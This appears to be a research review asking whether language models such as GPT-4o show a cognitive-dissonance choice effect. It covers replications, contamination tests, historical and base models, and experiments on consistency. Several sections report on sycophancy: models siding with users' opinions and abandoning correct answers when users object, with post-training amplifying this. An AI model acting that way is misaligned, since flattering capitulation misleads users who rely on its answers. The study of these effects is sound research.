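The replicators claim to have shown that one well-known effect is unreliable, not to have refuted dissonance theory. Felt freedom could still matter in situations that a laboratory reminder cannot create, but the replication is better evidence about the reminder than the earlier small studies were.

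Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint, reports that military conscription does not produce the favourable attitudes that induced compliance predicts, that hazing does not predict greater solidarity in student fraternities, and that cults tend not to survive failed prophecies. The conscription result is weak evidence against the choice effect, because conscripts have no choice and the theory would predict little change in their attitudes. An average effect of zero could also hide differences between groups of people, which the planned analysis in *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is meant to look for across 18 of the replication's countries.

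### People or the textbook

The replication changes which parts of the GPT-4o result look human. Compared with students who wrote the neutral essay, those instructed to argue for higher fees moved by 0.97 − 0.47 = 0.50 points, and those who freely chose to do so moved by 1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53. The instructed essay therefore had 94 per cent of the effect of the free one, compared with about 76 per cent in GPT-4o. If people who had no choice hardly changed, as the textbook account holds, the human figure would be near zero.

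If the replication is right, people shift even when they have little choice, and offering them a choice adds no measurable shift. That would nearly reverse the interpretation by Lehr and colleagues, who regarded the model's large shift under orders as unusual and its extra shift with choice as humanlike. A model with a strong choice effect may match the textbook account better than it matches how people behave.

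The replication makes it less likely that GPT-4o learned the choice effect from people whose own attitudes had changed in this way, but it does not prove that the model learned it from textbooks. Jones and Harris found that when people judge a writer's opinion from an essay, they give the essay more weight if the writer chose which position to argue. Ordinary writing contains many such judgements, and a model could have learned the effect from them.

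The replication appeared only a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so most of what the model could have read about choice would have presented the effect as established. Researchers could test the influence of such descriptions by training a model further on invented articles reporting that people change their attitudes more under orders, then running the essay experiment without mentioning psychology. If the model's choice effect shrank or reversed, that would show that descriptions can control the effect, though it might still have originally come from something else.

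### Experiments with and without their names

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026), Bose tried to separate such explanations for several other classic effects. The experiments varied whether the prompt named the effect under study or presented the task as routine. They also varied whether the model received the textbook task or a "counterfactual" version with the same structure but invented content. For example, the model might match strings of made-up symbols instead of comparing the lengths of lines. A third variation added a sentence giving the model an agreeable or disagreeable personality.

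Bose completed five experiments. The one on conformity used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, while the other four used only gpt-oss-120B. The table gives gpt-oss-120B's results, without an added personality, for four of the five experiments. The conformity figure is how often the model repeated a wrong answer that everyone else in the group had given. For anchoring, 0 means an irrelevant number had no effect on the model's estimate, and 1 means the estimate moved all the way to that number. The framing figure is how much more often the model chose a safe option when the prompt described outcomes as gains rather than losses. The sunk cost figure is how much more often it continued a failing project after money had been spent on it.

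| | Textbook task, unnamed | Invented task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

The model conformed only when the prompt named the conformity experiment, and sometimes stated the correct answer before giving the group's wrong one. Neither Llama model conformed much under either label. With the agreeable personality and the label together, Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 46.2 per cent of the textbook trials but only 3.8 per cent of the invented ones, which suggests that it had memorised something specific to the famous version. The framing effect, by contrast, was larger on invented content, which rules out simple recall of the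 published figures. The model could still have learned the general lesson that people treat gains and losses differently.

In the fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between members of arbitrary groups. It refused so often, and so unevenly across conditions, that Bose treats the refusals as the main finding.

Bose uses "recognition" for effects that depend on the label and "simulation" for changes produced by the added personality, but the two are not fully separated. A prompt that mentions a conformity experiment may make the model conform because of the word "conformity", whether or not the model recognises the experiment. Bose proposes giving the wrong label, such as "anchoring" for a conformity task, but has not yet run that test. The personality sentences also overlap with the behaviour under study, since a model told that it values group harmony may just be following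 instructions. Bose also acknowledges that most results come from one model, that each version used a single scenario, and that nobody can verify that the invented content was absent from the training text.

Bose completed five experiments and ran two others, on reciprocity and false consensus, that Bose considered failures. None of them tested induced compliance, but the design shows what such a test would need. In Bose's terms, the GPT-4o experiment was unnamed, because its prompts never mentioned dissonance. If GPT-4o had needed the label, as gpt-oss-120B did for conformity, the choice effect should not have appeared. But the cover story said the essays were for a future study, and its reason for wanting one side closely resembles the one in the standard script, where a committee already has enough arguments against higher fees. Bose did not test whether such cues are enough to produce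 an effect without a name.

Replacing Putin with an invented ruler would therefore not be enough, because the model could still recognise the procedure. An essay about an invented ruler would probably also shift the ratings more, since the model would know nothing else about him. In the anchoring experiment, the model similarly ignored the irrelevant number when it knew the answer and adopted it almost entirely when the quantity was invented. Researchers should measure how much choice adds to the shift, and they should disguise the offer of choice as well as the topic.

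### Small changes of wording

A model that has learned the usual result of a familiar test may repeat it even when the test is reworded to mean something different. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by changing a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. In one, for example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners. They compared ratings from 374 people with those from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

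People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all the scenarios, the average rating changed by 2.20 points in people, 0.42 in GPT-4o-mini, 1.18 in Llama and 1.25 in Centaur, whose extra training on human responses made little difference. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's fell from 0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.53 on the altered ones.

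Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. They assume that the original scenarios were common in the training text but did not check. Some of the altered scenarios are bizarre, such as one in which a man stops his wife "from leaving earth or interacting with aliens", and people disagreed widely about many of them. Newer models may handle such changes better. Although the experiment concerned moral judgements rather than dissonance, it shows that a model's agreement with people on a familiar test is weak evidence that it will agree with them on an unfamiliar one.

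Researchers could apply the same method to the essay experiment by telling a model that it must praise Putin but can freely choose the essay's title. The prompt would keep the words "freely choose" but remove the choice of sides. If the shift in the ratings grew as much as it does when the model can choose a side, the model would be reacting to the phrase.

### A model from before 1957

The most direct way to rule out contamination is to test a model trained on text with no dissonance research in it. Text from before 1957, when Festinger published his theory, would meet that condition almost by definition. An earlier cutoff would be safer, because Janis and King published their work on self-persuasion in 1954.

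Several such models exist. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They also describe Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, and the Ranke-4B models, whose training text ends between 1913 and 1946. The StoriesLM models have cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, some before Festinger's book and some after, but at 110 million parameters they are far too small to write a persuasive essay. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) used GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 at an estimated cost of $1,440.

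Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's knowledge of events, its reasoning and its ability to follow instructions. They report no induced compliance experiment on it and mention none in their survey of other historical models.

A historical model would need an essay topic from its own period, such as free trade or votes for women, and a request in period English. Style can affect a model's answers. TypewriterLM's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent when Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in older prose. Researchers would then compare the historical model's opinions when it could choose which essay to write and when it was assigned one, as Lehr and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

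Selecting texts by catalogue date can still let in later material. Information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM, and Luo and colleagues traced it to a long-running publication that the library had catalogued under the year it began. Such leaks were rare, at no more than 0.6 per cent of later events even on a lenient count, but a volume from 1964 could also discuss cognitive dissonance. Training a model to follow instructions can also introduce modern habits, because developers often use answers or judgements from modern models. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's example answers to words found in pre-1913 passages, plus a short list of function words, but they still used modern models to help write the instructions and select the examples.

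If a historical model showed the choice effect despite these precautions, the effect could not require descriptions of dissonance experiments. Ordinary writing would be a much more plausible source, although older books also contain observations about self-justification. Benjamin Franklin's autobiography, for instance, tells how a political rival became friendlier after lending Franklin a book. The result would also not settle whether the model had a drive for consistency or was inferring things about the writer, as a reader would.

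A negative result would be harder to interpret because TypewriterLM is much weaker than GPT-4o, and about 99 per cent of its training text comes from books, which contain fewer everyday conversations than the web. Researchers could deal with this by training a second copy on the same text plus several thousand descriptions of dissonance experiments, rewritten in period English. If only the second copy showed the choice effect, the descriptions would have produced it. If neither did, the models might be too weak for the test.

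Researchers could make the same comparison with modern text by training one model on an ordinary collection and another on the same collection with dissonance research filtered out. This would allow more capable models and avoid the differences between texts from different centuries. The filter would have to catch paraphrases as well as technical terms, since self-help books and management advice often repeat the theory without naming it.

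## Which stage of training produces the pattern

Lehr and colleagues tested only the finished GPT-4o, so their results cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, and outsiders therefore have to use open models, whose developers often publish versions from several stages of training. These usually include the base model, a version after instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) and a version after preference tuning (training towards answers that people or other models ranked higher).

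### What post-training could add

Post-training gives the model one main speaker. In pretraining it learns to predict every speaker's words, but afterwards developers typically train it to produce only the assistant's side of the conversation, as G. and Lindsey point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). An essay in the assistant's turn may therefore affect the model's next answer more than the same essay on an anonymous web page would.

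Post-training can also strengthen sycophancy and, as noted earlier, reward consistency directly. Even a mild preference for consistent answers can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) starts from the usual objective of preference tuning, which is to find the probabilities π that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(x, y) is the estimated human approval of answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far the tuned model has moved from it, and β sets how much approval counts against that movement. The solution is

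π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before tuning the model gives a rating that agrees with its essay 60 per cent of the time, and that raters prefer such answers by enough that β times the difference in approval is 1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e, from 1.5 to about 4.1, which raises its probability to about 80 per cent. Tuning has turned a weak tendency from pretraining into a strong one, and someone who saw only the finished model could not tell how much of it came from each stage.

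### Thirty-two biases and two pretrained models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as anchoring. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model separately on each collection, which they call cross-tuning. Biases that come from the finetuning data should be similar in models tuned on the same collection, while biases that come from pretraining should be similar in models with the same base.

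They repeated each tuning with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt designed to bring out the bias. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect and a positive score means an effect in the same direction as in humans.

The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases 1.33. Models tuned on the same instruction data were 1.24 apart, and models tuned on different data 1.28. Sharing a base therefore brought models 11 per cent closer, while sharing instruction data brought them 4 per cent closer. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had tuned showed the same pattern.

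Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The evidence favours pretraining over instruction data, but the groups overlap a good deal, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data. The random seed also mattered more than the averages suggest. Three runs of T5 on Flan gave scores of −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring one's own group. GPT-4o has a single training history, so a second model trained the same way might have a much stronger or weaker choice effect.

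None of the 32 biases is an induced compliance effect or any other effect that psychologists usually explain by dissonance. The nearest is escalation of commitment, in which someone continues a failing project because of what they have already invested in it. On that bias, the four combinations of base model and instruction data scored between 0.00 and 0.06 when averaged over seeds, so the researchers had almost no effect to trace to a training stage. For cognitive consistency, their result supports only a general expectation that pretraining matters a good deal.

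A bias may also come from pretraining but appear only after tuning. One test measured belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After their original tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. With the instruction data swapped, they averaged −0.23 and 0.08, so each model's bias had the same sign as after its original tuning, though T5's was weak. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias that tuning brings out.

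If cognitive consistency worked like this, pretraining would determine what kind of consistency a model could develop, but the model would show it only after tuning. Language would be an important cause of the pattern but not enough to produce it alone.

### How much agreement comes from tuning

Itzhak and colleagues (2024) found that instruction-tuned models often have stronger biases than their base models, including some that the base models do not show. Sycophancy is the best-studied candidate for such a bias, and many researchers have attributed it to preference tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested that explanation in three open model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

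In the opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs and then asks which of two positions the model supports. A score of 50 per cent would mean no tendency to side with the user. The advice test measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The rebuttal test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher figures indicate more sycophancy.

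| Test | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-tuned | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
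| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Yang and colleagues stress that the instruction-tuned models already reached at least 92 per cent of the preference-tuned models' scores. That percentage understates the effect of preference tuning in some cases, because the base models already scored high. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points from the base version to the preference-tuned one, and preference tuning accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

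Whether language is sufficient depends on how the base model compares with all the later stages of training. On opinions, the base models sided with the user about 72 per cent of the time and the released models about 93 per cent. Relative to a baseline of 50 per cent, about half of the final tendency was present after pretraining, and post-training added the rest. On advice, most of the change came with instruction tuning. Instruction data often include answers generated by fully trained chatbots, so the preferences used to train those chatbots may have influenced this stage too.

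The rebuttal scores seem to conflict with *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 versions of models from five families. After a model correctly answered a multiple-choice question, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned its answer more often than its base did, even on questions where both started equally confident. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least confident.

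The kind of objection probably explains part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that offered arguments and supposed citations, while this reply gave no reason. When Yao and colleagues instead had the user name another answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 switched to it about half the time. Base models also produce more malformed answers, which are hard to grade in free text.

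Keeping an answer when someone objects is a simple form of consistency, and post-training weakened it. But a base model that keeps its answer might not be committed to it, since it could also do so because it tends to repeat the letter it just produced.

Yao and colleagues also placed claims about the answer before the question and varied who made them. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. In comparisons of ten pairs of claims across the families and four sets of questions, the released models favoured the same claim as their base models in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mostly changed how far each claim moved the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly found that many of the attention heads (parts of the network that carry information from earlier text to later text) behind Llama-3.1-8B's agreement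 with users already existed in the base model. The strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect after tuning.

In the same experiment, the user's "I insist the answer is B" generally moved models further than "I think the answer might be B". But GPT-4o's ratings moved less when Lehr and colleagues insisted on an essay, the opposite of what one would expect if it had merely been pleasing the user. Insisting on a task is not quite the same as insisting on an answer, but sycophancy still explains part of the overall shift better than it explains the choice effect.

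Tuning can also make a model less pliable. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that instruction tuning made every model it compared less likely to repeat a group's answer. Because tuning strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, neither the sycophancy results nor those for the 32 biases can replace a direct test of cognitive consistency.

### Many characters, then one

One popular account gives both stages of training a role. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Talking to a chatbot is then something like talking to a character in a story the model is writing. In a shorter statement of the idea, *persona selection model*, Anthropic says that humanlike behaviour appears to be the default, so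 developers do not have to instil it.

On this account, the essay experiment's result would arise because people in human writing tend to stand by what they chose to say, the model learned to simulate such people, and the assistant inherited the habit. If so, a base model should also show the choice effect when the text gives it an ordinary character to continue, even one who has nothing to do with AI. A theory based only on post-training does not predict this. If only the assistant showed the effect, it would more likely come from how developers trained that character.

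Other evidence suggests that post-training does more than select a character. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is a measure of uncertainty, as each model read its own text and text from other models. Post-trained models had lower entropy on their own text, even when all the models had answered the same questions.

They tracked this effect through the training of OLMo-3 32B and found it essentially absent from the base model. It appeared after instruction tuning, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After preference tuning, it also appeared in the user's turn and in text without chat formatting. A final stage, which rewarded checkable answers, widened it. Similarly, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that the chat model could recognise its own writing, while the base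 model could barely do so or not at all.

Human text may be enough to teach a model that Anna's words are better evidence about Anna than about Boris. But if a model also gives extra weight to text because it is in the model's own style, that probably requires post-training. Lower entropy on such text does not show that the model gives it extra weight, because a model can predict its own style easily without letting an earlier essay in that style influence its opinion more.

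### Earlier answers before and after tuning

The closest available comparison of consistency in base and tuned models uses single-word answers rather than essays. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, for example whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. He inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how this changed the probabilities for the second. He told the models to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey.

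Three of the 22 models were base models with a tuned counterpart. The table shows how often the second answer moved in the same direction as the first, and the average absolute change in the probability of "Yes".

| Model | Same direction, base | Same direction, tuned | Size of change, base | Size of change, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 48% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
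| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 44% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The influence of an earlier answer does not require post-training, since all three base models showed it. Post-training increased it in one family, reduced it in another and left it about the same in the third. In all 22 models, removing a single pattern from the model's internal state eliminated at least 83 per cent of the influence.

The percentages may fall after tuning because tuned models respond more to what the questions mean, so the drop does not show that tuning makes models less consistent. Consistency sometimes requires the second answer to move the other way. Someone who has called a tomato a fruit, for example, should be less willing to call it a vegetable. A base model that moves towards "Yes" after almost every "Yes" may only be repeating a word. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) similarly reports that instruction tuning shifts models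 from an automatic response to repeated items towards a more controlled one.

The character requested in the prompt can matter as much as the training. In a later version of Qwen3 4B, the second answer followed the first in 12 per cent of pairs when the model answered as a survey respondent and in 81 per cent when it answered as a helpful assistant. Armstrong did not test whether an answer attributed to someone else would have had the same influence, and he did not offer the models a choice. The experiment shows that base models have carry-over, which was never much in doubt, but not whether they have a choice effect.

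### Running the essay experiment on a base model

Nobody appears to have published an induced compliance experiment on a base model, or on successive versions of one open model. The experiment would not be difficult, but researchers would have to adapt the prompts from the GPT-4o study, which address an assistant. They might also have to remove the chat formatting, since *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish.

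Researchers could instead write the experiment as a plain transcript. An editor asks Anna, a freelance writer, for an essay about Putin. In half the transcripts, he mentions that he is short of favourable essays but lets her choose a side. In the other half, he tells her to write a favourable one. After her essay, the editor asks her, as a separate matter, to rate Putin with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the transcript stops before her answer. Other versions would contain critical essays or essays about the normal distribution. The same essays should appear in both the choice and no-choice transcripts.

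There is no need to have the model write the answer. Researchers can read the probability p(k) that it gives to each number k and calculate the average rating:

R = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k), for k from 1 to 7.

Suppose the probabilities for 1 to 7 are 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.20, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04. They add up to 0.72, and the ratings multiplied by their probabilities add up to 3.24, so R is 3.24/0.72, or 4.5. The remaining 0.28 goes to other continuations, such as Anna changing the subject. If that share were much larger, the average would mean little. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of multiple-choice answer letters in this way and compared them with what the models went on to write. The two agreed at least 98.5 per cent of the time, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter.

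As in the GPT-4o study, the choice effect is how much offering a choice widens the gap in R between favourable and critical essays. Researchers would calculate it from the same transcripts for the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model. They should also run the experiment in chat format on the tuned versions, since otherwise a difference from GPT-4o could come from the format rather than the training.

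Post-training complicates the comparison between base and tuned models because it concentrates much more probability on a model's top answer. Yao and colleagues found that it increased the top answer's lead over the runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty. Suppose a base model gives Putin a rating above 4 with probability 0.50 and a tuned model does so with probability 0.95. If an essay raises the log-odds of such a rating by 1 in both, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.98. The essay seems to have influenced the base model far more, although it changed the log-odds equally in both. Researchers should therefore report the change in log-odds as well as in the average rating.

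If the base model showed a choice effect of about the same size as the tuned versions, post-training would not be needed to explain the pattern. If the effect first appeared after instruction tuning, it would likely come from the example dialogues, and if it first appeared after preference tuning, it would likely come from the raters' preferences. An effect that was small in the base model and grew at each stage would support the view that post-training amplifies a tendency learned in pretraining. Even a clear effect in the base model would not quite establish Lehr's claim about human language, because recent pretraining text includes chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model in its comparison whose training text contained no such output.

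If a base model didn't show the effect, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model might have failed to follow the transcript. Researchers could check this by having the model complete some transcripts with a third person's description of what Anna really thinks of Putin. If that description reflected her essay but her own rating did not, the model would have followed the essay. Researchers could also tune the base model on about a thousand dialogues that contain no opinions and no offers of choice. These dialogues could hardly teach the choice effect, so if it appeared after tuning, the tuning would have brought out something from pretraining, like the latent biases that Itzhak and colleagues propose.

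Some developers also publish versions of a model saved during pretraining. Yao and colleagues cite a study of OLMo-3 that found an internal pattern linked to sycophancy very early in pretraining, and the finished model inherited it. Running Anna's transcripts on such versions would show when the choice effect begins. If the effect appeared together with the model's ability to tell that a chosen essay is better evidence of its writer's views than an assigned one, it would probably come from inference about the writer. If the model had this ability long before Anna's own ratings depended on her having a choice, that inference alone would not explain the effect.

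## Whether models act to reduce inconsistency

A model could show the choice effect at every stage of training and still have no drive for consistency. Festinger compared dissonance to hunger, which suggests how to tell a drive from a habit. Hunger grows the longer someone goes without food. A hungry person who finds the fridge empty looks in the cupboard, and stops looking after eating.

A model with a comparable drive would respond to conflict itself, so it would behave differently when given two contradictory statements than when given two compatible ones on the same subject. A larger conflict would produce a larger response. If researchers blocked one way of reducing the conflict, the model would use another more, and it would stop once the conflict was gone.

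The essay experiment barely tests whether models act to reduce inconsistency. Lehr and colleagues measured only one way a model could do so, changing its rating of Putin, and GPT-4o usually rated his leadership near the neutral point, so neither essay contradicted its view much. To test for another way, researchers could have a model give a firm opinion and then write an essay against it, telling the model in half the conversations that its opinion is final. They would then ask how much the topic matters and whether the essay was only an exercise. A model with a drive for consistency should dismiss the essay more often when it cannot revise its opinion, whereas carry-over gives no reason to expect that difference.

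### Giving way to evidence

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, come closer to varying the size of a conflict. They use "cognitive dissonance" to mean a clash between a model's earlier answer and new information. Some of their 12 health claims were clearly false, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism. Others overstated a real effect, and others put a reasonable point in absolute terms, such as that walking more than 7,500 steps a day has no further benefit.

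Each model first rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, gave its reasons, and wrote a counter-claim against its own position. In a new prompt, Qi and Lerman showed the model its earlier rating and reasons, followed by the counter-claim, which they attributed to one of four sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). The supposed evidence also had four levels, from a pilot study of 24 people to a randomised trial of 8,200. The model then re-rated the original claim ten times for each combination, and the researchers used its most common answer.

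They call their measure of persuadability Trust Elasticity:

TE = d · (s₁ − s₀) / (a · e).

Here s₀ is the first rating, s₁ is the later one, and a and e are the levels of authority and evidence, each from 1 to 4. The factor d is +1 if the first rating was 4 or lower and −1 otherwise. A positive value means the model moved towards the counter-claim, and a negative value means it moved away, which the researchers call backfire. The table gives the averages.

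| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.245 |

Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were nearly immune to persuasion on the clearly false claims. The formula exaggerates this immunity because it gives the same movement a lower score when the source and evidence are stronger. A model that moves two points scores 2 if a Reddit user cites a pilot study, but only 0.125 (2/16) if the WHO cites a randomised trial. When the source was the WHO, the models moved an average of one to two points towards the clearly false claims, a considerable shift on a seven-point scale.

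The measure also makes it hard to see whether a stronger challenge had more effect. For one overstated claim, Grok-3 scored 2.00, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.50 as the Reddit user's evidence improved. Multiplying each score by a · e gives a shift of two points every time, so the quality of the evidence made no difference. The source's authority did matter for the false claims. But a sensible reader would also believe the WHO more readily than an anonymous stranger, so even a steady increase in the shift would not be evidence of dissonance. Dissonance would require the model's own earlier answer to change how it responds to the evidence. Qi and Lerman could not test this because they always showed the model that answer.

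The paper's main text reports no consistent backfire, but its appendix describes strong backfire. The appendix appears to have left out the factor d. If so, most of the backfire it describes is persuasion with the wrong sign. For example, the appendix gives Llama −6.00 for one combination on a claim about stretching, although Llama's average for that claim is +1.49. Of the 48 averages, each for one model on one claim, only five are negative, and the lowest is −0.16.

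Qi and Lerman also looked inside the two open models, Qwen and Llama. They calculated the entropy H of the probabilities that a model gave to the seven ratings, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all seven were equally likely. They then compared H with the confidence C that the model stated:

gap = C − (1 − H).

A model that states a confidence of 0.9 when H is 0.4 is overconfident, with a gap of 0.3. In Qwen, this gap was correlated with the size of Trust Elasticity (r = 0.18), but the change in H between the first and later ratings was not significantly correlated with it. In Llama, only the change in H was significantly correlated with the size of Trust Elasticity (r = 0.19). These correlations each account for less than 4 per cent of the variation. Qwen's overall correlation combines one of +0.45 on overstated claims with one of −0.41 on false claims.

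If uncertainty worked like discomfort in Festinger's theory, it should rise when a model encounters the conflicting claim and fall after the model has dealt with it. Qi and Lerman measured uncertainty only before the conflict and as the model gave its new rating, so they could not observe a rise followed by a fall. Even between the two measurements, uncertainty fell on some claims and rose on others.

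### Scoring rationalisation

People also reduce dissonance by finding excuses. The dissonance part of *AI Through the Human Lens* tried to measure this in Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios containing a conflict, and GPT-4o mini expanded them into 200 variations. Llama 3.1 405B then scored the three models' responses.

| Scale | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
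|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (0–4) | 0.74 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| Internal consistency (0–2) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Complexity of rationalisation (0–3) | 2.41 | 2.21 | 2.25 |
| Sensitivity to context (0–2) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The paper interprets this as few contradictions and frequent justification, and classifies between 59.5 and 86 per cent of each model's responses as low in dissonance. But a higher internal consistency score is supposed to mean more coherent reasoning, so averages near zero would mean that almost every response was incoherent, which doesn't fit the low contradiction scores. The judge may have reversed that scale. The paper also treats a higher total score as a sign of more dissonance, even though more coherent reasoning would raise the total.

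A larger problem is that the study had no scenarios without a contradiction for comparison. Chatbots tend to explain themselves at length whatever the question, so a high rationalisation score may not be due to the contradiction. A single model gave all the scores, and it belongs to the same family as one of the models it scored.

### Contradictory self-descriptions

A more direct test is to give a model a chance to resolve a contradiction. *The Artificial Self*, a work on how AI systems understand what they are, describes incoherent self-models as unstable. In 2026, a follow-up experiment tested whether five models would abandon an incoherent self-model if given the option.

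The experimenter began each conversation with a description of what the model was. One description identified it with its weights, and another with the current conversation. Some versions also contained sentences that contradicted the rest of the description. The model then read seven descriptions, including its own, and rated on a five-point scale how much it would like to switch to each. The experiment produced 29,400 ratings.

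Every coherent description had a higher average rating than its contradictory version, although no model saw both in the same conversation. But models rated a contradictory description much more favorably when they had received it themselves. Its rating, averaged over the five models, was the highest of the seven in 36 of the 48 combinations of given description and alternatives, and second highest in the other 12.

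GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for much of this, since both rated their own contradictory description highest in every combination. GPT-4o rarely mentioned a contradiction. Another model searched its 840 answers and found such remarks in only 63, though it may have missed a few. Grok pointed out contradictions in the alternatives but called its own description consistent.

The more capable models in the test kept the contradictory description less often. GPT-5.2 preferred a bare statement that it was an AI assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes criticised the other descriptions and overlooked the same fault in its own. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and often rejected the description, but sometimes defended it. In one answer it called the contradictions productive, and in another it treated them as planted sentences it could set aside. The experimenter found no case where Opus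 4.6 similarly defended a description it had not been given.

Those defences are the closest thing here to a choice between ways of reducing inconsistency. Opus 4.6 seems to have justified the contradictions in some answers and dismissed them as unimportant in others. However, the prompt asked the models to reason about their ratings, which invites justification. The experimenter also gave examples of the defences without counting them, and didn't block any of the ways to reduce inconsistency. A count would be informative only if it showed more defences when switching was impossible.

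GPT-4o's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a drive. It could have removed the contradiction, without losing anything, by switching to the coherent description that was available. Switching might have created another conflict, between what the model had been told it is and what it said it would like to be, but avoiding that conflict would be agreement with the prompt, which carry-over already explains. The general preference for coherent descriptions doesn't require a drive either, since a coherent speaker is easier to predict.

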